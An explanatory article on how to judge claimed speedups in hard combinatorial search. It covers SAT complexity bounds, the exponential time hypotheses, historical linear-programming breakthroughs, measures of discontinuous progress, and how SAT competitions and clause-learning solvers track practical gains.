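# Judging claims of sudden algorithmic breakthroughs in hard combinatorial search

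## What hard combinatorial search is, and what a claimed speedup can mean

Combinatorial search is the task of finding a solution among a finite but very large set of candidates. Examples include assigning nurses to shifts and checking that no sequence of inputs can put a computer chip into a faulty state. The task is hard because the number of candidates grows so fast as the problem gets larger. A salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 6 × 10^16 round trips. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about two years to check them all, and 20 times as long if there were one more city.

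Computer scientists have found ways to avoid much of this growth for some problems and some inputs. People also repeatedly announce that a hard search problem has suddenly become much easier, but "easier" can mean very different things, for example that someone has proved a theorem about inputs of unlimited size or that a program has won a contest. Telling these apart takes a little theory, most of which developed around a single problem.

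### Satisfiability and NP-completeness

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, introduce it with a formula in three variables, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)

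Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable inside it is a literal. The formula is true when every clause contains at least one true literal. Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false satisfies the formula, because x2 makes the first, third and fourth clauses true and ¬x3 makes the second true. Three variables allow 2^3 = 8 assignments, and checking all eight by hand shows that four satisfy the formula. None of the four satisfies both (¬x2) and (¬x3), so adding these one-literal clauses makes the formula unsatisfiable.

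Each clause in this formula has at most three literals, so it is an instance (one concrete input) of 3-SAT. In k-SAT, each clause has at most k literals.

Brute force tries every assignment, which takes about 2^n steps for n variables. At a billion assignments per second, 60 variables take 36 years and 70 take 37,000. Checking a single proposed assignment is quick at any size because it takes only one pass through the clauses. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length). Problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time make up the class P.

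In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP translates efficiently into it. Researchers have since shown that many other problems, including scheduling and route planning, are NP-complete too. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP, and P would equal NP. Most theorists expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

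### How far below 2^n

If polynomial time is out of reach, the next best goal is a smaller exponential running time. A worst-case bound guarantees a running time for every instance of a given size n. By convention, these bounds ignore polynomial factors, so most of the older ones reduce to the form c^n, where the constant c is the growth rate. Brute force has a growth rate of 2, and in 1985 Monien and Speckenmeyer lowered the rate for 3-SAT to 1.618.

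Two simple randomised algorithms later did much better. Schöning analysed one of them, a random walk first presented in 1999, in *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart*. The algorithm starts from a random assignment. While some clause is false, it picks a false clause, chooses one of its three literals at random and flips that variable. After 3n flips without success, it restarts from a new random assignment. Progress can be measured by the number of variables on which the current assignment differs from a fixed satisfying assignment. At least one of the three variables in a false clause must differ, so each flip reduces this number with probability at least 1/3. If that probability is exactly 1/3, a walk that starts j steps away reaches the satisfying assignment with probability (1/2)^j. Averaging over random starting points gives (3/4)^n, so about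 (4/3)^n restarts suffice.

The other algorithm is PPSZ, named after its inventors. Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues (2005) gave the full journal account. PPSZ goes through the variables in random order. If a small set of clauses already forces a variable's value, PPSZ sets it to that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Every forced variable saves a factor of two. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) recounts the classical analysis, which covers formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment and shows that the clauses force each variable with probability at least about 2 − 2 ln 2, or 0.614. That leaves coin tosses for 0.386n variables, and 2^(0.386n) is 1.307^n.

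For more than a decade, no one could extend this analysis to formulas with several satisfying assignments. The first PPSZ bound for them was 1.3633^n. Schöning's walk improved on it, and a combination of the two algorithms reached 1.32373^n in 2004. Then Hertli (2011), in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*, proved that a bound of 1.307^n holds in general.

After that, the record barely improved. In July 2026, Jiang and Cai lowered the general bound from 1.307031594^n to 1.307031578^n. The new bound is half the old one only for formulas with more than 50 million variables, and at that size both running times are far too long to be feasible. They tightened the analysis without changing the algorithm, so no program became faster.

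### The two exponential-time hypotheses

*Complexity of k-SAT* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999) had already posed in precise form the question of whether the growth rate could keep falling towards 1. Let s_k be the infimum (greatest lower bound) of all numbers δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time O(2^(δn)).

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that s_k > 0 for every k ≥ 3, which is the same as s_3 > 0.
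- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that s_k approaches 1 as k grows.

Under ETH, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn). Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k at which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), so the constant in the exponent approaches 1, its brute-force value, as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi only listed finding evidence for this limit of 1 as an open problem. By 2012, Cygan, Dell and colleagues were using it as a working assumption in *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT*, though they conceded that there might be no consensus on its plausibility.

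In this notation the PPSZ record is s_3 ≤ 0.3863, and ETH was the claim that s_3 is greater than zero. In October 2026 AI systems refuted ETH and SETH by finding algorithms for k-SAT that run in subexponential time, 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. The true value of s_3 is therefore zero. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, points out that a separate algorithm for each constant c, with no recipe for combining them, would be a weaker result but still enough to contradict the original statement of ETH.

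Subexponential running times such as 2^(n/log n) and 2^(√n) still eventually exceed every polynomial, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves P versus NP open, as the consultant John D. Cook (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L for some fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are not that fast. For formulas whose clauses may be of any length, nobody has yet achieved a growth rate below 2 in the number of variables.

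### Why solvers cope with millions of variables

None of these bounds describes how SAT solvers perform in practice. Li, Chung and colleagues write in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas* that modern solvers easily handle industrial instances with tens of millions of variables and clauses. At ten million variables, 1.307^n has more than a million digits.

The hardest formula of each size determines the worst-case bound, but formulas from chip or software verification are usually far easier. People build chips and software out of modules, and the resulting formulas keep some of that structure, with variables in clusters that have comparatively few links between them. The dominant solver design, which learns a new clause from each dead end, appears to exploit this structure.

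The evidence linking a formula's structure to its solving time is mostly correlational. Li and colleagues measured clustering at several levels, from large communities of variables down to the smaller ones inside them. Using these measures, a classifier sorted formulas into categories such as industrial and random with about 99% accuracy, and a regression predicted solving time fairly well (adjusted R² of 0.85). But other researchers have constructed strongly clustered formulas whose shortest refutations, in the proof system these solvers use, are exponentially long. Another possible explanation is that industrial formulas have small backdoors, which are sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once their values are fixed. But *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) reports that industrial formulas often have large backdoors and that backdoor size correlates only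 weakly with running time.

The latest proposal is the "proofdoor", roughly a way of refuting a formula piece by piece while carrying forward only a short summary of the earlier pieces. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reports that scrambling easy formulas enlarged their proofdoors and slowed the solver, which is better evidence than a correlation. Still, running a solver on a new family of formulas is the practical way to find out whether it can handle them.

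### Four kinds of claim

Given this gap between theory and practice, an announcement of faster search could mean at least four things.

A claimed speedup could mean a better worst-case bound. Such a bound is a theorem that covers every instance, and others can check the proof. But it gives no information about the running time at any particular size, and as the PPSZ record shows, it can leave existing software unchanged.

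A better result on random or structured instances covers only some of the possible inputs. Lincoln and Yedidia's *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability*, for example, speeds up a search of Schöning's type on randomly chosen formulas. The algorithm counts how many clauses each sampled assignment satisfies and searches only around assignments with unusually high counts. On a formula designed to mislead it, the count may not be a useful guide. In Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target, the worst-case exponent has stood at n/2 since 1974, while *Solve worst-case Subset Sum faster than 2^(n/2)*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, gives about 0.29n for random instances. With 100 numbers, a reader who overlooks the word "random" would underestimate the worst-case running time by a factor of 2^21, or about two million.

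A benchmark speedup is measured on particular formulas, with a particular time limit and against particular rival programs. Around 2000, the first clause-learning solvers tackled formulas from bounded model checking, which looks for errors that a hardware design could reach within a fixed number of steps. Fichte and colleagues put the speedup at up to a factor of 100 over any other approach. It changed no worst-case bound, but it probably mattered more to chip designers than any theorem mentioned so far.

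Lastly, faster hardware carries out the same steps in less time. Fichte and colleagues describe a contest between 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and conclude that algorithms account for most of the progress in SAT solving. As of 2023, they saw no real benefit yet from massively parallel chips such as graphics processors, because learned clauses are hard to share among many parallel processes. Claims about quantum computers usually combine a new machine with a new algorithm.

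### What a 1,000-fold speedup buys

Suppose a company announces a machine that searches 1,000 times as fast. If the running time is 2^n, the machine can handle d more variables in the same time, where 2^d = 1,000, so d = log₂ 1,000, or about 10. If the running time is 1.307^n, d is ln 1,000 / ln 1.307, or about 26. The table gives the approximate largest size that can be solved in 10^18 steps (some 30 years at a billion steps per second) and in 1,000 times as many, ignoring polynomial factors in the exponential rows.

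| Running time | Size at 10^18 steps | Size at 10^21 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 1.618^n | 86 | 100 | 14 |
| (4/3)^n | 144 | 168 | 24 |
| 1.307^n | 155 | 181 | 26 |
| n^3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |

The table's rows show the effect of a constant factor, and its columns show the effect of a change in growth rate. Going from 2^n to 1.307^n on the same machine raises the feasible size from 60 variables to 155. Brute force would need a machine more than 10^28 times as fast to reach 155 variables, and the required factor would rise with every further variable. Under exponential growth, a constant-factor speedup adds only a fixed number of variables to the feasible size.

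A constant-factor speedup can still be useful. With a factor of 1,000, a firm that solves formulas of the same size every night would see a three-hour job finish in 11 seconds. The speedup also allows larger formulas, and the gain in size is greatest where running time already grows slowly on the instances that people actually have. Impagliazzo and Paturi cite experiments from the 1990s in which the running time on hard 3-SAT instances grew only as 2^(n/17). At that rate, a factor of 1,000 adds about 170 variables. On an industrial family where solving time is nearly proportional to size, it allows formulas almost 1,000 times as large.

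A lower growth rate guarantees a speedup only on sufficiently large inputs. The polynomial factors and constants that the notation hides can be so large that the older method is faster at every input size anyone will use.

### Four questions for an announcement

How to check whether a claim is correct depends on the kind of claim. A theorem needs a proof that other people or a computer can check, and a benchmark result needs someone else to rerun it. Even a single output can be hard to check. A satisfying assignment is quick to verify, but Fichte and colleagues recall that the organisers of the early solver competitions had no technique for verifying a program's answer that a formula was unsatisfiable.

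The size of a claimed speedup depends on the baseline, the existing method to which the announcement compares the new one. At 60 variables, 1.307^n is smaller than 2^n by a factor of about 100 billion, so a program that beats brute force 1,000-fold at that size is not impressive.

An algorithm with a lower growth rate is faster than its rivals only above some crossover size, which may be 50 variables or may be larger than any input that could physically exist. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) puts the crossover for one of the algorithms that refuted ETH at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables for general 3-SAT, even after improvements.

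How much a faster SAT algorithm helps with other NP problems depends on how much larger they become when translated into SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, but with a slower algorithm, the translation can cancel the gain. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with N = n² variables, an algorithm that solves formulas in time 2^(√N) takes 2^n steps on the original problem. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the October 2026 result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm does not speed up Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. To make all of NP subexponential by this route, the exponent for 3-SAT would have to grow more slowly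 than any fixed power of n.

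## How to define a sudden jump, and how often algorithms make one

An advance is sudden only relative to the pace of progress before it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies that the research group AI Impacts updated until 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far ahead of the extrapolated trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it brings 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it brings at least 100.

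Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 when last measured, five years ago. A new device now brings it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts (2019) points out in a separate account of its method that, because of this subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress in one step does not count as a discontinuity.

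The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. In total, 63 events produced 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many of these stood out only against sparse or erratic data, so a researcher judged whether each one clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls those that did "robust". Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. On average, a trend had one such discontinuity per thousand years.

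Two of the trends concerned software: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest up to 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. None of the 38 trends tracked the running time of an algorithm.

### The choice of metric and trend

The same event can be a huge jump on one metric and no jump on another. AI Impacts estimated that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

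The choice of trend matters as much. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, in a pattern closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend. AI Impacts chose its curves by judgment and reconsidered them with each new data point. This seems reasonable, but it leaves room for disagreement about any single case.

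The size of a jump in the 3-SAT record depends just as much on when the trend starts. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 took the exponent from 0.386n to below every fixed multiple of n. That equals about 50 years of progress at the trend's rate if the trend starts with the 1985 record, but hundreds of thousands of years if it starts in 2011, because the record barely moved after that.

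### How often algorithms improve

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to reconstruct the history of 113 algorithm families. Each family consists of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows with input size, ignoring constant factors.

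Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs. Some may already have had an optimal algorithm, and others remained intractable. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. One example is building optimal binary search trees, which are structures for looking up stored items quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time, but Donald Knuth published a polynomial-time method in 1971.

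Sherry and Thompson also compared each algorithm family's improvement with hardware's, using a standard series of chip benchmarks from 1978 to 2017. The result depends heavily on input size.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Size has this effect because when two algorithms' step counts grow at different rates, the ratio between them grows with the input. The maximum subarray problem asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 another took about n. The gain is n², which is a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares the trillion-fold gain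 with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over 30 years. At that pace, about 41% a year, hardware would take 80 years to match the algorithmic gain on the longer list and 40 years on the shorter one.

Histories like this do not fit AI Impacts' definition well. The average algorithm family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm, too few data points to make a trend. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly. Almost any step will look like a jump against such a record, and few could be robust in AI Impacts' sense. The frequency of steps may be more informative. From 1940 to 2019, a family whose best running time was n³ had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and one at n² had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n. Improvements were most common in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and became rarer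 in later decades. These figures predate the algorithms that AI systems found in autumn 2026, so they may understate the current rate.

The 14% of families that improved dramatically should not serve as a base rate for problems like SAT. Nearly a third of all families began with an algorithm that took exponential time or worse, and the ones that later got below exponential time were problems that can be solved in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time only if P equals NP.

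### Jumps on paper and jumps in use

A table of asymptotic bounds contains many jumps that no user ever noticed, in some cases because both the old and the new algorithm are too slow to run. Sherry and Thompson give the example of an improvement from 2^(2n) to 2^n steps at n = 1 billion. The new algorithm takes fewer steps by a factor of 2^1,000,000,000, but no computer could run either one, so they count improvements from one exponential running time to another as zero. Under this rule, all the progress on 3-SAT from 2^n to 1.307^n counts as zero. That is fair for a formula with 1,000 variables, but too harsh for one with 150, which brute force cannot solve though a 1.307^n algorithm might.

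Constant factors can also cancel a gain. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors multiply large enough matrices in fewer steps than earlier methods, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of any of them. To check whether this is typical, they reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families. At n = 1 million, the improvement was almost the same with and without the constants. But they warn that the remaining families may be different, because complicated algorithms are likely to have larger constants and are less likely to come with a step count. A newly announced algorithm whose proof runs to dozens of pages is probably more like the algorithms in those remaining families.

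Conversely, users can experience a jump that appears in no table of bounds. Integer programming means finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints, and many scheduling and routing problems take this form. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver that Bixby helped develop, on identical machines and 1,892 models from industry and research. The largest improvement came in 1998, when a new version ran more than ten times as fast as its predecessor. Bixby considers this arguably the first time that users could solve a significant fraction of non-trivial real problems with the default settings. The improvement required no new theorem because it came from ideas that researchers had published over the previous thirty years, almost none of which commercial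 programs had used.

CPLEX's tenfold gain was not even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Two earlier releases had made CPLEX about 17 times as fast since 1991, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take about six years. Because the measure counts years of prior progress, the faster a field has been improving, the larger a gain must be to qualify.

### Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, 1979

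Linear programming is the version of the problem without the whole-number requirement. An oil company might use it to decide how much crude to send to each refinery. The permitted solutions form a solid with flat faces, and a best solution lies at one of its corners. George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947. It moves along the edges from corner to corner, always towards a better value. It worked very well in practice, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems that force it through exponentially many corners, and nobody then knew of a polynomial-time alternative.

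In February 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan published the ellipsoid method in four pages, without proofs. The method starts with an enormous sphere that contains a solution, if one exists. It then replaces the sphere with a series of smaller and smaller ellipsoids, until it can round the centre of one of them to an exact solution. That summer, two Hungarian mathematicians at Stanford, Péter Gács and László Lovász, worked out the missing proofs in a couple of days.

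In theory this was a jump from exponential to polynomial time, but the Simons Foundation's profile *Margaret Wright* (2014) reports that the new method was almost always much slower than simplex in numerical tests. Todd (2005), in *Leonid Khachiyan, 1952–2005*, gives two reasons. The number of iterations seems to be close to the worst-case bound in practice, whereas simplex rarely comes near its own, and the method produces systems of equations that are very sensitive to rounding errors.

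The newspapers announced a different breakthrough. The Guardian's *Russian way with the mathematical travelling salesman* (1979) credited Khachiyan with an answer to "one of the most baffling problems in computer calculation". The New York Times put the story on its front page, linked the discovery to the travelling salesman problem and suggested that it might affect secret codes. *Revisiting “The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979”* (2026), a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, traces the confusion to one muddled passage in an otherwise accurate article in *Science*. The New York Times printed a correction in March 1980 that wrongly implied Khachiyan had exaggerated.

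The newspapers' claim was implausible from the start. A salesman must either take a road or skip it, but linear programming allows fractional answers, such as taking half a road. Theorists also had a reason to expect a polynomial algorithm for linear programming because, as Bixby notes, they already knew that both "yes" and "no" answers to a linear programming question have short proofs. No NP-complete problem is known to have this property, so Khachiyan's success gave no reason to expect a polynomial algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

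### Karmarkar's interior-point method, 1984

Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories announced a polynomial-time method that was meant to be fast in practice too. It moves through the inside of the solid. At each step, it warps the shape so that the current point lies at the centre, then moves in the direction that most improves the solution. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, gives its worst-case running time as (mn² + n³)L for m variables, n constraints and input data of length L. Khachiyan's bound was larger by a factor of n.

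Gleick (1984) reported in The New York Times that early versions of Karmarkar's algorithm at Bell Labs appeared to be many times faster than simplex. In the same story, Dantzig praised the theory but warned that "the results are not all in yet". At a conference in Boston in 1985, Karmarkar claimed that his algorithm would be 50 or 100 times as fast as the best simplex programs. Shanno remembers the audience as sceptical and somewhat annoyed.

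Outsiders could not settle the matter because AT&T treated the work as proprietary. Its commercial product, KORBX, came with its own eight-processor supercomputer and cost millions of dollars. A member of the KORBX team later told Shanno that the package used affine scaling, a simpler interior-point method from 1967, and not Karmarkar's own algorithm. For years AT&T claimed strong results for KORBX without publishing them. When some results appeared, Shanno and two colleagues compared them in 1989 with results from their own interior-point program, and KORBX did worse. Bixby also describes KORBX as largely a commercial failure. Shanno's team was selling a competing product, and Bixby worked on another. Still, KORBX did not survive the competition of the early 1990s.

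The idea was also less new than it had seemed. At the same Boston conference, Margaret Wright presented a proof that Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of a method that Fiacco and McCormick had described in a 1968 book. They had noted that their method applied to linear programming but did not pursue this because they expected the simplex method to outperform it.

Nevertheless, Karmarkar's paper changed the field. In the mid-1980s, most specialists thought that simplex programs had little room left for improvement. Competition from his interior-point method revived interest in them, and the solver company Gurobi (2015) notes in its slides that simplex algorithms "unexpectedly kept pace" through the 1990s. *Commentary—Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods*, written a decade after Karmarkar's announcement, reports an advantage for interior-point methods on many very large, sparse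 problems (those in which each constraint involves few of the variables). Bixby found that better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times as fast at linear programming between 1988 and 2004, while better machines contributed a factor of 1,600. The figure for algorithms uses the fastest of three methods on each model, two of them forms of simplex, so it does not show how much of the gain came from Karmarkar's idea.

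A 3,300-fold gain in 16 years averages about 66% a year. At that rate a 50-fold gain takes less than eight years, so even if Karmarkar's figure was right in 1985, it would soon have been out of date as a comparison with simplex. The same factor would probably count as a jump of many decades if measured against the slow decade before 1984. The lasting change was in the rate of progress. AI Impacts records a similar pattern in superconductors, where a new material was 140 years ahead of the trend in 1987 and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvins a year instead of 0.41.

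### Survey propagation, 2002

The physicists Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina applied methods from the study of disordered materials to SAT in *Analytic and Algorithmic Solution of Random Satisfiability Problems* (2002). They considered formulas whose clauses are chosen at random. The most important property of such a formula is its ratio of clauses to variables. In random 3-SAT, almost every large formula is satisfiable below a ratio of about 4.27, and almost none is above it. Formulas just below this threshold are particularly hard to solve. According to the physicists' analysis, which was not a rigorous proof, the solutions to these formulas split into many clusters far apart, and a search that changes a few variables at a time gets stuck between them.

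This analysis led to an algorithm called survey propagation. Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina build it in *Survey propagation* from a simpler procedure, which stores a 0 or a 1 for each variable in each clause. A 1 is a warning that the clause's other variables are all tending towards values that would leave the clause false, so this variable has to make it true. The procedure updates these numbers until they stop changing. If the links between clauses and variables contain no loops, the result shows whether the formula is satisfiable and, if it is, leads to a solution. But random formulas contain loops, and different clusters of solutions imply different warnings. Survey propagation therefore replaces each 0 or 1 with an estimate of how often the warning occurs across all clusters. It uses these estimates to fix some variables, simplifies the formula and repeats, then leaves the easy remainder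 to a conventional search program.

In tests, Braunstein and colleagues solved random formulas that appeared far larger than any existing program could handle. *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations* describes survey propagation as effective very close to the threshold, where local search methods typically fail. The algorithm was a large and real jump for these formulas, even though nobody could prove that it always converges.

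Clause-learning solvers dominated industrial use before survey propagation and still do, although Hayes (2003) thought the new method might well have important practical applications. Industrial formulas are not random. Survey propagation also looks only for satisfying assignments and cannot prove that none exists, which is what a chip designer checking for faults usually wants to show. It did not improve the worst-case bounds either.

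### Claims that nobody counts

All these figures come from selected cases. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many of them through questions on social media and a bounty on its website, and deliberately favoured technologies and metrics that seemed likely to show one. It found large, robust jumps in 32% of its trends, which it regards as at best an upper bound for technology in general. Sherry and Thompson's sample is less affected by selection, because they took every algorithm family that their textbooks treated as important, whether or not it had improved. But they left out approximate methods and rules of thumb, which practical search relies on heavily.

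Neither count includes announced advances that turned out to be wrong. At a mathematical programming symposium in 1973, participants passed round yet another manuscript claiming a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, and asked one another whether anyone had found the error yet. Someone soon did. Histories of the subject usually begin with Khachiyan's algorithm six years later, so readers who rely on them will overestimate how often such claims are correct.

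To judge a new announcement, one would need to know what share of similar announcements proved correct. The number of real jumps per century is not enough to work this out, because it leaves out the claims that failed. Even a complete list of announcements would have to be scored carefully. Khachiyan's theorem was correct, but most people in 1979 heard about it as a breakthrough on the travelling salesman problem, which it was not.

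## What SAT competitions show about the pace of progress

The SAT competitions have run almost every year since 2002, mostly with formulas from industry and research. The organisers publish results for the losing solvers as well as the winners, so the record includes failures that most histories of algorithms leave out. Few hard search problems have such a long record of practical progress, but the results are easy to misread without some knowledge of how solvers work and how the organisers score them.

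### How clause learning works

Nearly all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values for variables, works out what each guess forces, and turns every dead end into a new clause. A formula with five variables is enough to show the method:

(¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (¬x4 ∨ x5) ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)

1. The solver guesses that x1 is true. This forces nothing, so it guesses that x2 is true, and then that x3 is true.
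2. With x1 and x3 true, only x4 can make the first clause true, so x4 must be true. The second clause then forces x5 to be true. Working out forced values in this way is called propagation.
3. Now x3, x4 and x5 are all true, which makes the third clause false. This is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the causes. It set x5 to true only because of x4, and x4 only because of x1 and x3. So x1 and x3 cannot both be true, and the solver adds the clause (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) to the formula.
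5. The guess about x2 played no part in the conflict. The solver therefore jumps back to the point just after its first guess and cancels the other two. The new clause forces x3 to be false, and the fourth clause then forces x2 to be true. Setting x4 to false makes every clause true, whatever the value of x5.

The older type of solver, which dates from 1962, would only have reversed the latest guess. In a large formula, hundreds of irrelevant guesses may lie between x1 and x3, and a solver that learned nothing from the conflict could hit it again under many combinations of those guesses. If a CDCL solver reaches a conflict that does not depend on any guess, the formula is unsatisfiable.

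### From GRASP to Kissat

| Year | Solver | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | GRASP | Clause learning and jumping back over irrelevant guesses |
| 2001 | Chaff | Much faster propagation, and guesses guided by recent conflicts |
| 2003 | MiniSat | A short, open program that other developers could extend |
| 2009 | Glucose | A score for deciding which learned clauses to keep |
| 2010 | Lingeling | Extensive inprocessing (simplifying the formula during the search) |
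| 2020 | Kissat | A compact and efficient combination of these techniques |

Propagation takes up most of a solver's time. Chaff saves much of it by watching only two literals in each clause. As long as neither becomes false, the clause cannot force anything, so the solver does not need to check it. Learning adds millions of clauses, which slow the solver down. To limit this, Glucose counts how many different guesses each learned clause's literals depend on, keeps the clauses with low counts and deletes many of the others.

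Later developers kept these ideas and added to them. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) reports that a new version of Kissat won every category of the main track that year, and that the runners-up were descendants of earlier versions. The university's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that Armin Biere, Kissat's lead developer, received an award that year for open-source code that many winning solvers were built on. The competition requires entrants to publish their code, so one team's improvement is usually available to the others a year later.

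### How the competition tests solvers

A solver could do well on familiar formulas because its developers had tuned it to them. In their call for entries, the SAT Competition's organisers therefore ask each main-track team to submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. At least ten must be of medium difficulty, meaning that MiniSat should need more than a minute to solve them and the team's own solver less than an hour. Not all the formulas in the main track are new, however. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 formulas for that year's main track, of which 184 were new submissions, 116 were older submissions that the organisers had not used before, and 100 came from an anniversary track.

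Each solver has 5,000 seconds per formula. A solver's PAR-2 score is its average running time over all formulas, with each timeout counted as twice the limit, or 10,000 seconds, so lower scores are better. In 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track with a score of 2,265 and 327 formulas solved, ahead of Kissat-public with 2,423 and 321. With 400 formulas, each timeout adds 25 seconds to the average. The winner had six fewer timeouts, which account for 150 of the roughly 160 seconds between the two scores. Speed on the formulas they solved hardly affected the result.

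A main-track solver must supply the assignment if it answers "satisfiable" and a proof if it answers "unsatisfiable". The proof usually consists of the clauses the solver learned, in order. To check the clause (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) from the example above, a checking program assumes that x1 and x3 are both true and propagates until the third clause becomes false. If every clause passes and the last step is a contradiction without assumptions, the formula is unsatisfiable. Formally verified software does the final check.

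In 2025 the checking software had 45,000 seconds per formula. If it ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. The organisers also disqualify solvers that give wrong answers. In the parallel track, where solvers use many processor cores, the 2026 rules require a certificate only for satisfiable formulas.

With these rules, wrong answers are a minor worry in the main track. Comparing results from different years is a harder problem, because both the formulas and the computers change.

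### Separating algorithms from hardware

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared solvers from around 2000 running on 2019 hardware with 2019 solvers running on hardware from around 2000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises the result as a near draw in the number of formulas solved. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, but they acknowledge that the comparison may not be like for like. For instance, developers wrote the newer solvers for machines with far more memory, so a 20-year-old computer probably puts them at a disadvantage.

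Comparing only the first and last solvers in a period cannot show whether progress came in steps. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) also tested solvers from the years between. They adapted the source code of past winners to modern compilers and ran all the solvers on the same hardware, using competition formulas from six years between 2002 and 2022. On the 2022 formulas, the winners of 2020 to 2022 take the top three places, and solvers released between 1992 and 2004 take the bottom four. But newer solvers do not always rank higher. The 2021 winner ranks above the 2022 winner on those same formulas, and the 2019 winner comes first on the 2002 formulas.

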